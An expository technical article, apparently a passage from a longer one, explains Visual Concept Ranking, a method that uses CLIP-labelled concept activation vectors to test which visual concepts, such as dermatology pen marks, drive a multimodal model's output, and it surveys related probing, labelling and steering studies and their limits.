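# Concept activation vectors in large multimodal models: testing which visual concepts drive the output

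## The models, the probe and the question the method asks

A concept activation vector is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that represents a human concept, such as "striped" or "ink on skin". Researchers fit these directions to find out which concepts a network's output depends on. They first did this for image classifiers and now also do it for large multimodal models (LMMs), which take images and text as input and produce text.

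In an example from dermatology, a user gives an LMM a photograph of a skin lesion, asks whether the lesion is benign or malignant, and starts the answer with "The lesion is". The model assigns a high probability to "malignant". The photograph also shows a purple pen mark, since dermatologists often mark a lesion before a biopsy. Marked lesions are mostly ones that a doctor already found suspicious, so a model could score well on such photographs by responding to the ink and ignoring the lesion. The ink would then be a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't a sound reason for the answer. The user can't tell from the answer alone whether the ink raised the probability. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding out, called Visual Concept Ranking (VCR),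 which fits a direction for each of thousands of words and ranks the words by how strongly the LMM's output responds to them.

### From a picture to the next word

An LMM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Most LMMs connect a vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), to a language model. The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that process a sequence of tokens and use an operation called attention to pass information between positions. The way the vision encoder and language model are connected varies between LMMs.

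Janizek and colleagues studied OpenFlamingo, a family of models that uses cross-attention. It is an open replication of DeepMind's Flamingo, in sizes from 3 to 9 billion parameters (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, *OpenFlamingo*, 2023). In the original design (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, *Flamingo*, 2022), a small module condenses the encoder's output to 64 visual tokens. A frozen language model receives visual information through extra layers inserted between its own, rather than through tokens added to the text sequence. In each extra layer, every text position computes a query, compares it with keys derived from the visual tokens, and takes in a weighted mix of the corresponding values. A learned gate scales this mix before it enters the language model. The gate starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered language model.

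The smallest OpenFlamingo models have a cross-attention layer for every layer of the language model, while the 4B models have one for every second layer and the 9B model has one for every fourth. Each text position attends directly only to the most recent image before it. So when a prompt contains several example images with their answers, the earlier images can affect the final answer only through the text that follows them.

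The Qwen-VL and Gemma 3 models put the image into the language model's input sequence. Gemma 3's encoder takes an image of 896 × 896 pixels (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). In the 4B model, the encoder divides the image into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and pooling reduces these 4,096 patches to 256 image tokens (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The language model then processes these 256 vectors alongside the vectors for the words of the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL likewise puts its patch vectors into the context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). Its successor, Qwen3-VL, also adds features from three depths of the vision encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model (Qwen, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

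Some newer models have no vision encoder. Most model sizes in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) have one, but the 12B model projects patches of 48 × 48 pixels into the language model with a single matrix multiplication. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes a similar design in Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab. A concept probe should in principle work on these models too, because it needs only the language model's activations.

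The last step is the same in all these designs. In the notation of *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), let $\mathbf{h}$ be the vector that the last layer outputs at the last token position, and let each vocabulary token $t$ have its own weight vector $\mathbf{w}_t$. The token's score, or logit, is $z_t = \mathbf{w}_t^{\top}\mathbf{h}$, and its probability is

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_{t'}}}.$$

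The model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens from one vector. If a word like "malignant" spans several tokens, its probability is the product of their probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it.

### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and token position for a given input. In a transformer the most useful activation to record is usually the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector at position $i$ changes from one layer to the next as

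$$\mathbf{x}_i^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{attention}_i + \text{MLP}_i,$$

where the attention term brings in information from other positions and the MLP term, the output of a small network, transforms what the position already holds. OpenFlamingo's cross-attention layers add one more term, which carries the image. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL the image has positions of its own, and ordinary attention moves its content to the text positions.

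These vectors contain 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 3,840 in Gemma 3 12B and 4,096 in InternVL2.5 8B, another open model, according to *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026). Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. For a single photograph, with 256 image tokens and, say, 20 text tokens, its residual stream contains about 24 million numbers.

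VCR keeps only one vector per image, taken from one layer at the last token of the prompt. In the skin example, the prompt ends with "The lesion is", so the vector comes from the position of "is", where the model predicts the next token. Any information from the photograph that affects this prediction has to reach that position by the final layer. Attention may move some of it there only after a middle layer, so a probe at that layer can miss it.

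### The model that labels the images

To find a direction for "ink", one needs to know which images show ink. VCR gets this from a second model, a vision-language model (VLM) of the CLIP type. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which its developers trained together so that an image and a fitting caption land close to each other in one shared space. For an image and a phrase it yields a single number, their similarity. As Alayrac and colleagues point out, such a model cannot generate language, so it could not answer the question about the lesion in its own words. (Many papers also use "VLM" for models that do write text. Here those are always LMMs.)

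The scores from the labelling VLM describe the images, while the activations and output of the LMM under study show what it computes from them. An auditor who ignores the activations and only correlates the VLM's scores with the LMM's answers can draw badly wrong conclusions, as Janizek and colleagues illustrate with chest radiographs. Suppose an LMM detects pneumonia from opacities in the lungs and does not use the marker that a hospital places in the corner of its films. If the marker appears mostly on the films of pneumonia patients in the auditor's collection, it will correlate strongly with the LMM's answers. The auditor will then report that the LMM uses the marker as a shortcut, even though removing it would not change the answers.

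In practice, the labeller and the studied model are only partly separate. VCR labels images with OpenCLIP, an open implementation of CLIP, and every OpenFlamingo model has a CLIP encoder as its vision component. CLIP also shaped the training data, because Gao and colleagues used image-text pairs from a collection limited to pairs above a fixed CLIP similarity. If CLIP encodes a visual feature poorly, the labels for it will be noisy and the LMM's activations may also carry little trace of it, so the feature could drop out of the ranking without anyone noticing.

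### The original concept activation vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) in work on image classifiers. A network operates on pixels and activations, whereas people think in terms like "striped", so the method lets the user define a concept by example. To test whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" output, the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer. Each picture is then represented by a point in a space with one dimension for each activation in that layer.

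Kim and colleagues then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of points. Its boundary is a flat surface, called a hyperplane when there are more than three dimensions. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the striped side. In some experiments, about 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to define a concept. The concept does not have to be one of the classes the network was trained on, and the method does not change the network.

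They then compute how the "zebra" score changes when the activation moves a small step along this direction, and summarise the results for many zebra pictures in a single number, the TCAV score. They also warn that the procedure always returns a vector, even for a concept set of randomly chosen pictures. The existence of a CAV is therefore not evidence that the network represents the concept.

The original method requires a user to gather pictures for each concept, which is not feasible for 20,000 words, so VCR replaces the hand-picked groups with the VLM's graded similarity scores. Since an LMM has no fixed list of classes, VCR also replaces the class score with the probability of a chosen word, such as "malignant".

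### Readable and used

A linear probe is a linear model that predicts a concept label from activations. If it predicts well on new images, the concept is readable from the activations. This doesn't show whether the output depends on the concept, which is what matters for the skin lesion.

A probe can detect a concept in a network's activation even if the network's output does not depend on that concept. Suppose a made-up network's activation consists of two numbers, $a_1$, which tracks ink, and $a_2$, which tracks the irregularity of the lesion, and its score for "malignant" is $S = 3a_2$. A probe can detect ink perfectly by copying $a_1$, yet moving the activation one unit along the ink direction $(1, 0)$ does not change $S$, which does not contain $a_1$. If the score were $S = 2a_1 + 3a_2$, the probe would be exactly the same, but the same step would raise the score by 2. The derivative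 of the score along the ink direction is therefore 0 in the first network and 2 in the second, a difference that the probe does not reveal.

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations correlate with a property, but not whether the model uses that property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limitation to how researchers train probes. They use the frozen activations of an already trained model, and the model's original task plays no part in the probe's training.

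Real networks can carry information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained text models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only pairs with past-tense main verbs, so tense could not help. A probe on the simplest of these models still recovered tense with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from word vectors trained beforehand on other text. With randomly initialised word vectors, accuracy for the same type of model fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. An LMM inherits far more from earlier training, through both its vision encoder and its language model, so we should expect a probe to detect ink in its activations whether or not the ink affects the diagnosis.

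A concept can also affect the output in layers where a probe detects it poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count simple shapes, then copied activations from its run on one image into its run on another. In the middle layers, copying a single object's activation could change the predicted count from one to two, even though probes did much worse there than in the final layers. In the final layers, probes on the patches containing objects predicted the count with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those activations no longer changed the model's prediction. This was one small network on toy images, but it means that a weak probe result is not a good reason to call a concept irrelevant.

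For LMMs the most direct evidence is from Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*. They used 197 pairs of images in which an edit changes the correct count, for example an ostrich with a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images and for only 6 of the edited ones. The true count was often there to be read. Among the answers that followed the familiar count, a probe at the last prompt token, the position VCR also uses, gave the true count more than half of its probability at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases. For the 7B model the share was 62.5%. (These probes were small neural networks, which can extract more than a linear probe.)

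Zhou and colleagues then replaced the activation at that position in the ordinary run with the one from the edited run. This had little effect in the middle layers. At layer 27 of 36, the average shift towards the true count, measured in the difference between the two logits, rose from 0.07 to 0.22. It reached 0.30 by the last layer, which multiplies the odds of the true count by only about 1.35. The result therefore depends heavily on the layer measured, and a count that is plainly readable can have very little influence on the answer.

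### The procedure in outline

VCR fits a probe for each word and then measures how the output responds. It starts from a few hundred unlabelled images, called the probe images, and a long list of words. Janizek and colleagues used the 20,000 most common English words plus dermatology terms.

1. A VLM scores every probe image against every word.
2. The LMM processes each image with the same prompt, and for each word a linear probe learns to predict the VLM's scores from the LMM's activations. The probe's weights, scaled to length one, are the word's CAV.
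3. For each image, the gradient shows how fast the log-probability of "malignant" changes as the activation moves along the CAV. The average over all images is the word's score.
4. The whole process runs again on resampled sets of images. The words whose scores differ reliably from zero go into the ranking.

Researchers using this approach don't need to suspect beforehand that ink matters. Janizek and colleagues compare it to genome-wide screens, which test many genetic variants without a prior hypothesis. They treat a high-ranking word as a hypothesis to check by altering images, and they found the ink markings in the skin photographs this way.

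The method needs a model with open weights. Step 2 requires the activations, and step 3 requires the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each number in the activation and is computed by working backwards through the model's weights. A commercial model behind an API exposes neither. Janizek and colleagues wanted to explain a shift in accuracy between patients with lighter and darker skin when the prompt includes worked examples. The shift had first appeared in GPT-4o, so they looked for an open model with a similar pattern and studied OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct instead. Whether GPT-4o shows the pattern for the same reasons is unknown.

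## Labelling images with concepts

A probe for "ink" requires every probe image to have a concept label, a number that measures how strongly the image shows ink. In the first work on CAVs, people supplied these labels by sorting images. Later methods use a CLIP-type model to sort the images. Some methods extract directions from the activations without labels and name the directions afterwards.

### Collecting examples by hand

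Even with about 30 pictures per concept, as Kim and colleagues used, a vocabulary of 20,000 words would require 600,000 pictures. Smaller sets give poor directions. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LG-CAV* using Broden, a collection of 63,305 images covering 1,197 visual concepts. They kept only images that show a single concept, which left 17,746 images for 468 concepts, and trained each CAV on 10 pictures with the concept and 10 without. On the remaining pictures, the CAVs were right 65% to 73% of the time, depending on the image classifier, compared with 50% for guessing.

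In medicine, sorting the images also requires specialists. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) say in *TextCAVs* that they looked for a method that doesn't need expert labels because those labels are expensive.

### Scoring every image against every word

VCR takes $N$ unlabelled images and $K$ words and fills a table with $N$ rows and $K$ columns. Let $\phi_v(I_i)$ be the vector that OpenCLIP's image encoder computes for image $i$, and $\phi_t(C_k)$ the vector that its text encoder computes for word $k$. The entry for this pair is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

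$$Y_{i,k} = \frac{\phi_v(I_i)^{\top}\phi_t(C_k)}{\|\phi_v(I_i)\|\,\|\phi_t(C_k)\|}.$$

Dividing by the two lengths keeps the score between −1 and 1, so only the directions of the vectors matter. Suppose the vector for a photograph has length 10, the vector for "ink" has length 8, and their inner product is 17.6. The label is then 17.6 / (10 × 8) = 0.22. With three photographs and two words, the whole table might look like this (the numbers are invented, but of a realistic size):

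| Photograph | "ink" | "hair" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lesion with a pen mark | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 2. Lesion on a scalp | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 3. Lesion on bare skin | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Each column holds the labels for one word, so the probe for "ink" learns to predict 0.22, 0.18 and 0.17 from the LMM's activations on the three photographs. Photograph 3 shows neither ink nor hair but still scores 0.17 for ink and 0.18 for hair, because CLIP scores don't drop to zero when a concept is missing. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 0.16 to 0.19 for images that show a concept, and 0.13 to 0.17 for images from a different class that never shows it. The labels therefore rank the images for a given word, but no fixed score separates images that show the concept from those that don't.

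Continuous labels have an advantage over yes/no labels because a faint pen mark can receive an intermediate score. Huang and colleagues argue that these graded scores carry more information for training a CAV than yes/no labels do.

The table is quick to compute because OpenCLIP encodes each image and each word only once. Janizek and colleagues timed VCR on 328 skin photographs. With 20,000 words, the table has 6.56 million entries, and a full run for one layer took 60 to 90 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Going from 500 words to 20,000 added 8 seconds. Extra images add much more time because the LMM has to run a forward and a backward pass on each one.

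### Choosing the words

VCR supplements its 20,000 common words with dermatology terms from SkinCon, a set of skin images annotated by specialists. Janizek and colleagues used about 10,000 words for chest radiographs and 3,000 for everyday photographs.

They call the search "hypothesis-free" and compare it with genome-wide screens, which also suggests how to read the results. A hit in such a screen usually marks a stretch of DNA rather than a single variant, because people inherit neighbouring variants together, and finding the variant responsible takes further work. A high-ranking word likewise marks a group of visual features that occur together in the images, and the word may name the wrong one.

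Despite its name, the search also relies on assumptions, because its vocabulary limits what it can find. No common English word means "pen mark that a dermatologist left before a biopsy", and in the skin photographs this feature appeared under "tattoo". Nicolson and colleagues used longer descriptions. For chest X-rays, they took 5,000 random sentences from radiologists' reports, which can describe findings such as a tube in its standard position. For everyday images, they asked a language model what usually appears around each class of object, what its visible parts are and which broader category it belongs to.

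### Two earlier methods for image classifiers

LG-CAV and TextCAVs both came out in 2024, before VCR, and both use a CLIP-type model to obtain CAVs for ordinary image classifiers. LG-CAV looks for a vector $\mathbf{v}$ whose cosine with the classifier's activations $f(x)$ reproduces the CLIP score $s(x)$ on a set $R$ of 1,000 probe images:

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R}\big(\cos(\mathbf{v}, f(x)) - s(x)\big)^2.$$

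In the Broden test this did worse than CAVs from hand-sorted pictures alone, at 67.2% against 68.9% on the classifier ResNet-18. Huang and colleagues blame a mismatch of scale, because cosines in the classifier's activation space have a different average and spread from CLIP's. They therefore rescaled the CLIP scores to the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the classifier's own cosines:

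$$\tilde{s}(x) = \frac{s(x) - \mu_{\text{CLIP}}}{\sigma_{\text{CLIP}}}\,\sigma_{\text{classifier}} + \mu_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Accuracy rose to 74.9%. Averaging the text vectors of several phrasings, such as "a bright photo of" and "a cropped photo of" the concept, raised it to 76.4%, and giving more weight to images that stably represent the concept raised it to 77.5%. These tests still used the 10 hand-sorted positive pictures per concept, both in the training loss and to compute the weights, so the final figure depends on both CLIP scores and human labels.

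VCR uses no hand-sorted pictures. Differences in the labels' spread don't affect it, because multiplying a column of labels by a constant only changes the length of the probe's weight vector, which VCR then scales to length one. Janizek and colleagues don't describe averaging over phrasings, though it would be easy to add.

TextCAVs doesn't score images against words at all. Nicolson and colleagues train a linear map $h$ from CLIP's space to the classifier's activation space, and a second map $g$ in the opposite direction. Any image has a vector in both spaces, so the maps can learn from images by converting one vector into the other:

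$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \|h(\mathbf{z}_{\text{CLIP}}) - \mathbf{z}_{\text{classifier}}\|^2 + \|g(\mathbf{z}_{\text{classifier}}) - \mathbf{z}_{\text{CLIP}}\|^2.$$

A text has a vector only in CLIP's space. To include texts, the loss has a further term that penalizes any difference between a vector and the result of passing it through both maps. The CAV for any phrase $c$ is then $h$ applied to the phrase's text vector. A user can type a new phrase and get its CAV immediately, although training the maps still takes a general collection of images.

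To test the method, Nicolson and colleagues planted a shortcut in chest X-ray data. They removed from the training set every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device such as a tube or pacemaker, so every remaining patient with atelectasis also had a device. They ranked the 5,000 report sentences by their influence on the "atelectasis" output. Of the top 50 sentences, 44 mentioned support devices, compared with 13 for a model trained on the full data. The share related to atelectasis itself fell from 56% to 4%.

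The shortcut is easy to see in that comparison, but an auditor normally has no clean model to compare with and might have taken even 13 out of 50 for a finding. Nicolson and colleagues can't tell whether such unexpected sentences reflect what the classifier uses, errors in the map $h$ or noise in the gradients. For this experiment they used BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-type model for biomedical images, whereas VCR labels skin photographs with the general-purpose OpenCLIP.

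### Finding directions first and naming them later

A vocabulary can also come last. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, present CoX-LMM, which extracts directions from an LMM's activations without any concept labels. The user picks a word, such as "dog", and collects images for which both the LMM's caption and a human caption contain it. For each image CoX-LMM records the residual stream at the position where the LMM predicts "dog". These vectors become the columns of a matrix $Z$, which the method approximates as a product $UV$ by solving

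$$\min_{U,V}\; \|Z - UV\|_F^2 + \lambda\|V\|_1 \quad \text{with } V \ge 0.$$

The columns of $U$ are 20 directions (the "dictionary"), each of length at most one. $V$ holds the amount of each direction in each image. The amounts can't be negative, and the second term of the formula pushes most of them to zero, so each image's vector becomes a sum of a few directions.

CoX-LMM then labels each direction in two ways. It shows the five images with the largest amounts of that direction, and it multiplies the direction by the LMM's output weights to find the words it makes most likely. The main experiments used an LMM that joins a frozen CLIP encoder to the language model OPT-6.7B. For "dog", one direction separated hot dogs from the animal. Others represented black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, running or playing, herds, and dogs together with cats. Nobody had to specify these concepts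 in advance, and unlike a word from a list, each direction accounts for some of the variation in the LMM's activations.

To check the names, Parekh and colleagues took new images, found the strongest direction in each and measured how well that direction's words fitted the image, using a score based on CLIP similarity. For "dog", the words scored 0.61, compared with 0.52 for random words and 0.78 for human captions. The method did not always beat simpler ones. For "bus", it scored 0.63, while a baseline that uses the longest activation vectors as its dictionary scored 0.67. The test also still relies on CLIP, so a poorly fitting name can pass if its CLIP similarity to the image is too high.

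CoX-LMM has a different purpose from VCR. Its directions describe how the LMM represents dogs, and Parekh and colleagues leave measuring the effect on the output to other methods. In the skin example, CoX-LMM could reveal that images with pen marks form their own group when the LMM predicts "malignant", but one would still have to measure whether the ink direction raises the probability of that word.

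The same group then looked at what happens to such directions when someone trains a model further. In 2025 Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, fine-tuned the LMM LLaVA on captions about places, colours or sentiments. They extracted 20 concept directions before and after, this time by clustering. Let $\mathbf{a}_m$ and $\mathbf{b}_m$ be the activations for image $m$ in the original and the fine-tuned model, and let $A_k$ be the set of images in which concept $k$ is the strongest. The shift vector of concept $k$ is the average change over those images:

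$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k}(\mathbf{b}_m - \mathbf{a}_m).$$

Some concepts changed only slightly, for example by gaining a few place words, while others became quite different. Adding $\Delta_k$ to the original direction usually brought its top words closer to those of the matching fine-tuned concept, but the match was only partial. This worked best when the individual images had all moved in a similar direction. For colour fine-tuning, the correlation between how consistently the images moved and how well the fine-tuned concept was recovered was 0.65. An auditor who fits concept directions to a base model should therefore refit them after fine-tuning.

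Khayatan and colleagues also computed vectors as the difference between two groups of activations and added them to LLaVA's residual stream while it answered questions. A vector from the activations for "yes" answers to those for "no" answers changed 828 answers from "yes" to "no" and lowered accuracy on other kinds of questions by about two percentage points. This is direct evidence that a direction in an LMM's activations can affect its output.

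### When many words share a label

VCR keeps a fixed vocabulary, so it depends on what CLIP makes of each word. Write $\mathbf{u}_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $\mathbf{t}_k$ for the vector of word $k$, both scaled to length one. The labels of two words $j$ and $k$ for the same image then differ by

$$Y_{i,k} - Y_{i,j} = \mathbf{u}_i^{\top}(\mathbf{t}_k - \mathbf{t}_j).$$

If CLIP places two words almost at the same point, they get nearly the same column and hence nearly the same CAV, so the ranking can't show which of them the LMM responds to. Even for less similar words, the columns are far from independent. Each column has 328 numbers, one per image, so at most 328 of the 20,000 columns can be linearly independent, and every other column is a weighted sum of those.

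Nicolson and colleagues remove near-synonyms before testing. If several concepts have text vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, they keep only the shortest concept. VCR keeps all near-synonyms in its rankings, as in an experiment by Janizek and colleagues with Imagenette, a public set of everyday photographs. They gave a 9-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo model pictures of fish and golf balls, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and ranked 3,000 words. For this experiment, they took the activations from an attention module at the 25th layer instead of the residual stream.

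The top 25 words for fish include "fish", "fishing", "fishery", "fisheries", "aquaculture", "freshwater", "carp", "bass" and "pike". It is reassuring that related words rank high together, but these nine amount to only one or two findings. The list also contains "syndicate", "unit", "discarded" and "marrow", six words for places or nationalities ("nunavut", "suriname", "guyana", "futuna", "peruvian" and "syrian"), and "sphere", which one would expect on the golf ball side.

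The golf-ball list includes "putting", "visor", "dotted" and "scottsdale" (a city known for its golf courses), but also "pantera", "docs" and "tapestry". Janizek and colleagues describe the fish words as semantically coherent, but about half of them aren't. CLIP may have learned "nunavut" from captions of photographs with lakes, boats and catches. If so, the word's column would track an outdoor setting. The word could also be noise. We can't tell which from the list, and the experiment didn't include edited images.

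### When a label follows the context

CLIP can also give a high score to an image that lacks the concept but shows things that usually appear with it. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this with parts of objects, such as the beak or tail of a bird. For each part, they compared images of a class that normally has it, both with and without the part visible, and images of a class that doesn't have it.

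For birds, the average score (cosine multiplied by 100) was 15.58 with the part visible and 15.61 without it, compared with 12.73 for the other class. The score clearly distinguished the classes but did not indicate whether the part was in the picture. Everyday objects averaged 19.35 with the part and 19.18 without, and historic buildings 18.16 and 18.09. In 40% to 50% of comparisons, the images without the part had the higher average. *CE-FAM* (2025), which also uses CLIP to explain image classifiers, similarly finds that prominent features sway CLIP and that it has trouble with finer-grained concepts.

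Similarly, in a collection of skin photographs, the "ink" labels could track the look of the close-ups that doctors take before a biopsy instead of the presence of ink. The probe would then learn a direction for that kind of photograph. VCR would correctly measure how strongly the LMM responds to this direction but report the result as "ink", and using the LMM's gradients would not correct the wrong name.

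### Position, negation and medical terms

Labels for some concepts, such as spatial relations, are unreliable on almost any image. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) tested OpenCLIP, the model family that VCR uses, on 412 photographs of two household objects. The model had to choose whether one object was on, under, left of or right of the other. Five sizes of OpenCLIP chose correctly 26% to 31% of the time, where guessing gives 25%, and neither more data nor larger models helped. People rarely mention spatial relations in captions. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in OpenCLIP's training data actually describe one, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%.

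The image vector may nevertheless contain the missing information. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, used the same photographs with ten CLIP-type encoders and asked each one to tell a photograph from its mirror image by means of a caption such as "left of". All ten performed at chance. The researchers then took half the difference between the vector of each image $I$ and that of its mirror image $FI$,

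$$\mathbf{z}^{-}(I) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbf{z}(I) - \mathbf{z}(FI)\big),$$

which isolates whatever changes when left and right swap. A linear probe on this part identified the relation with 77% to 99% accuracy. Yet when they searched a million captions for wordings that would do the same, nine of the ten encoders stayed near chance. In cluttered scenes even a probe on the full image vector failed.

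Part of the problem comes from how CLIP encodes text. According to *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), its text encoder preserves 98% of the signal about colour in a caption's words but only 52% of the signal about spatial relations, and a wider encoder does no better.

This probably helps to explain why VCR failed on left/right and top/bottom in its tests on synthetic images. If the column for "left" has little to do with position, the probe can't find a position direction, however well the LMM represents position. The two cases aren't exactly alike, because those tests varied where a single object appeared in the image, whereas Kamath and colleagues and Mostajabdaveh and Zhou studied the relation between two objects.

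CLIP models are worse at negation. Kamath and colleagues gave five OpenCLIP models an image of an object and four captions of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]", only one of which was true. The models chose the true caption 12% to 13% of the time, about half the 25% expected from guessing, because they tended to pick captions that name an attribute the object does have. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the vectors of affirmed and negated phrases as practically indistinguishable, and *Not Just What's There* (2026) shows that CLIP's text vectors for "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman" are close together.

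Single words mostly avoid this problem, but an auditor can't add "skin without ink" to the list and expect it to behave as the opposite of "ink". The problem also casts some doubt on part of LG-CAV. Huang and colleagues used their CAVs to fine-tune classifiers, and for datasets with many classes they described each class as "a photo of class k, not k′", where k′ is the class the classifier most often confuses with k. ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 69.8% to 70.3%, but the word "not" may have contributed little to that gain.

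The evidence is thinner for specialist medical terms. Janizek and colleagues don't report how accurately OpenCLIP scores the dermatology terms in their list, and OpenCLIP gets the one case they examine closely wrong. "Purpura/Petechiae" refers to purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin, but the images with the highest values for this concept showed blue and purple ink. One might expect a model trained mostly on ordinary web captions to match the colour but miss the diagnosis. VCR could instead use MONET, a CLIP-type model for dermatology, without any other change to the method, since VCR only needs images and texts in one shared space.

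A small amount of human labelling may work better. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that first predict concepts and then derive their answer from them. They spread a few expert labels to the remaining images with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts similar values for images with similar CLIP vectors. With labels for as little as 1% of the data, their concept predictions were more accurate than those of methods that rely on a CLIP-type model alone. The approach uses the image vectors but not the text encoder, so it might even work for left and right in simple scenes.

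An auditor using VCR could apply the same idea after the ranking. Labelling 328 photographs for 20,000 words isn't feasible, but a dermatologist could take about an hour to mark which photographs show ink. Fitting a new probe to those labels would show whether the direction VCR labelled "tattoo" stands for ink.

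## Reading activations and fitting a concept direction

VCR needs the LMM's activations on the labeled images to turn the labels for "ink" into a direction inside the LMM. Janizek and colleagues fit the directions for all words to the same set of activations, which has one vector per image.

### One vector per image

The vector at the last prompt token usually comes from the language model's final block. Counting from zero, this is layer 23 in OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct and layer 31 in OpenFlamingo-4B. The vectors form the rows of an activation matrix $A$, which has one row for each of the $N$ images and one column for each of the $D$ numbers in a vector. For 328 skin photographs, $A$ has 328 rows and about 2,000 columns.

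Everything in the prompt except the query image stays the same, including any worked examples and their order, so the rows of $A$ differ only because the query images differ. But the directions are specific to this prompt, so an auditor who rewords the question has to collect the activations again and refit the directions.

Some evidence favours reading at the end of the prompt. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT 7B, an LMM that puts image tokens into the language model's input. They averaged the residual stream over all image tokens and trained linear probes to predict which of 1,000 ImageNet classes an image belongs to. The probes did about as well as linear classifiers on top of self-supervised image models. Many visual categories are therefore linearly readable in an LMM, as VCR assumes.

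Rajaram and colleagues also tested whether the output depends on these directions. For 50 random pairs of classes, they took the difference between the two classes' average activations and added it to every image token. When they shifted the activations for a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. Changes of the same size had less effect in deeper layers. Setting all image tokens to zero in early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but doing so after layer 12 made almost no difference. They conclude that the image information had moved to the text tokens by then. A probe on the image tokens in a late layer could therefore find a concept whose representation in those tokens no longer affects the output.

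The zeroing test is weaker than it looks because it scored whether the descriptions were coherent, not whether they were correct. The steering result supports the same conclusion, though. Rajaram and colleagues leave cross-attention models such as OpenFlamingo to future work. In those models, the language model's sequence has no positions for image patches, so a probe of its residual stream has to use text positions anyway.

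Rajaram and colleagues tested whether they could derive a concept's direction from its name instead of from images. They tried the output weights for class names and the activations that the names produce as text. Neither steered the model better than random vectors when added to the image tokens.

By the final block, the model has almost finished computing the next token, so a vector read there may contain more information about the answer than about the ink. If the model answers "malignant" more often for marked lesions, a probe can predict the ink labels partly from the answer.

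### The prompt changes the activations

The same image can produce different activations when the question changes. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) showed this for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, using images of a few coloured shapes with a question placed before the image. They trained probes to predict from an object's image tokens whether the question was about that object. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. When they replaced the question with an empty prompt or a plain description of the objects, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer.

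They then computed the average difference between an object's activations when the question concerns it and when it doesn't, and used this difference vector to change answers. For example, if an image contains one green shape and the question asks how many there are, adding the vector to the tokens of a blue cross can change the answer from one to two. This worked in about 60% of the counting cases and nearly always in the other tasks.

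In later layers, the question also changed how strongly the image tokens represented particular attributes. An instruction to focus on shape moved an object's activations further along the direction for its shape, with little change along the direction for its colour. An instruction to focus on colour moved them mainly along the colour direction. When Song and colleagues froze the object's activations from a given layer onwards, the model became less confident in the correct answer.

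For this reason, VCR needs a fixed prompt, and a ranking for "Is this lesion benign or malignant?" may not hold for "Describe this image". The mechanism must be different in OpenFlamingo, because its vision encoder never receives the text. There, the question changes what the text positions take from the visual tokens, but not the visual tokens themselves. In Qwen2.5-VL, each token attends only to earlier ones, so a question after the image leaves the image tokens unchanged, while worked examples before the image can alter them.

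### Directions differ from layer to layer

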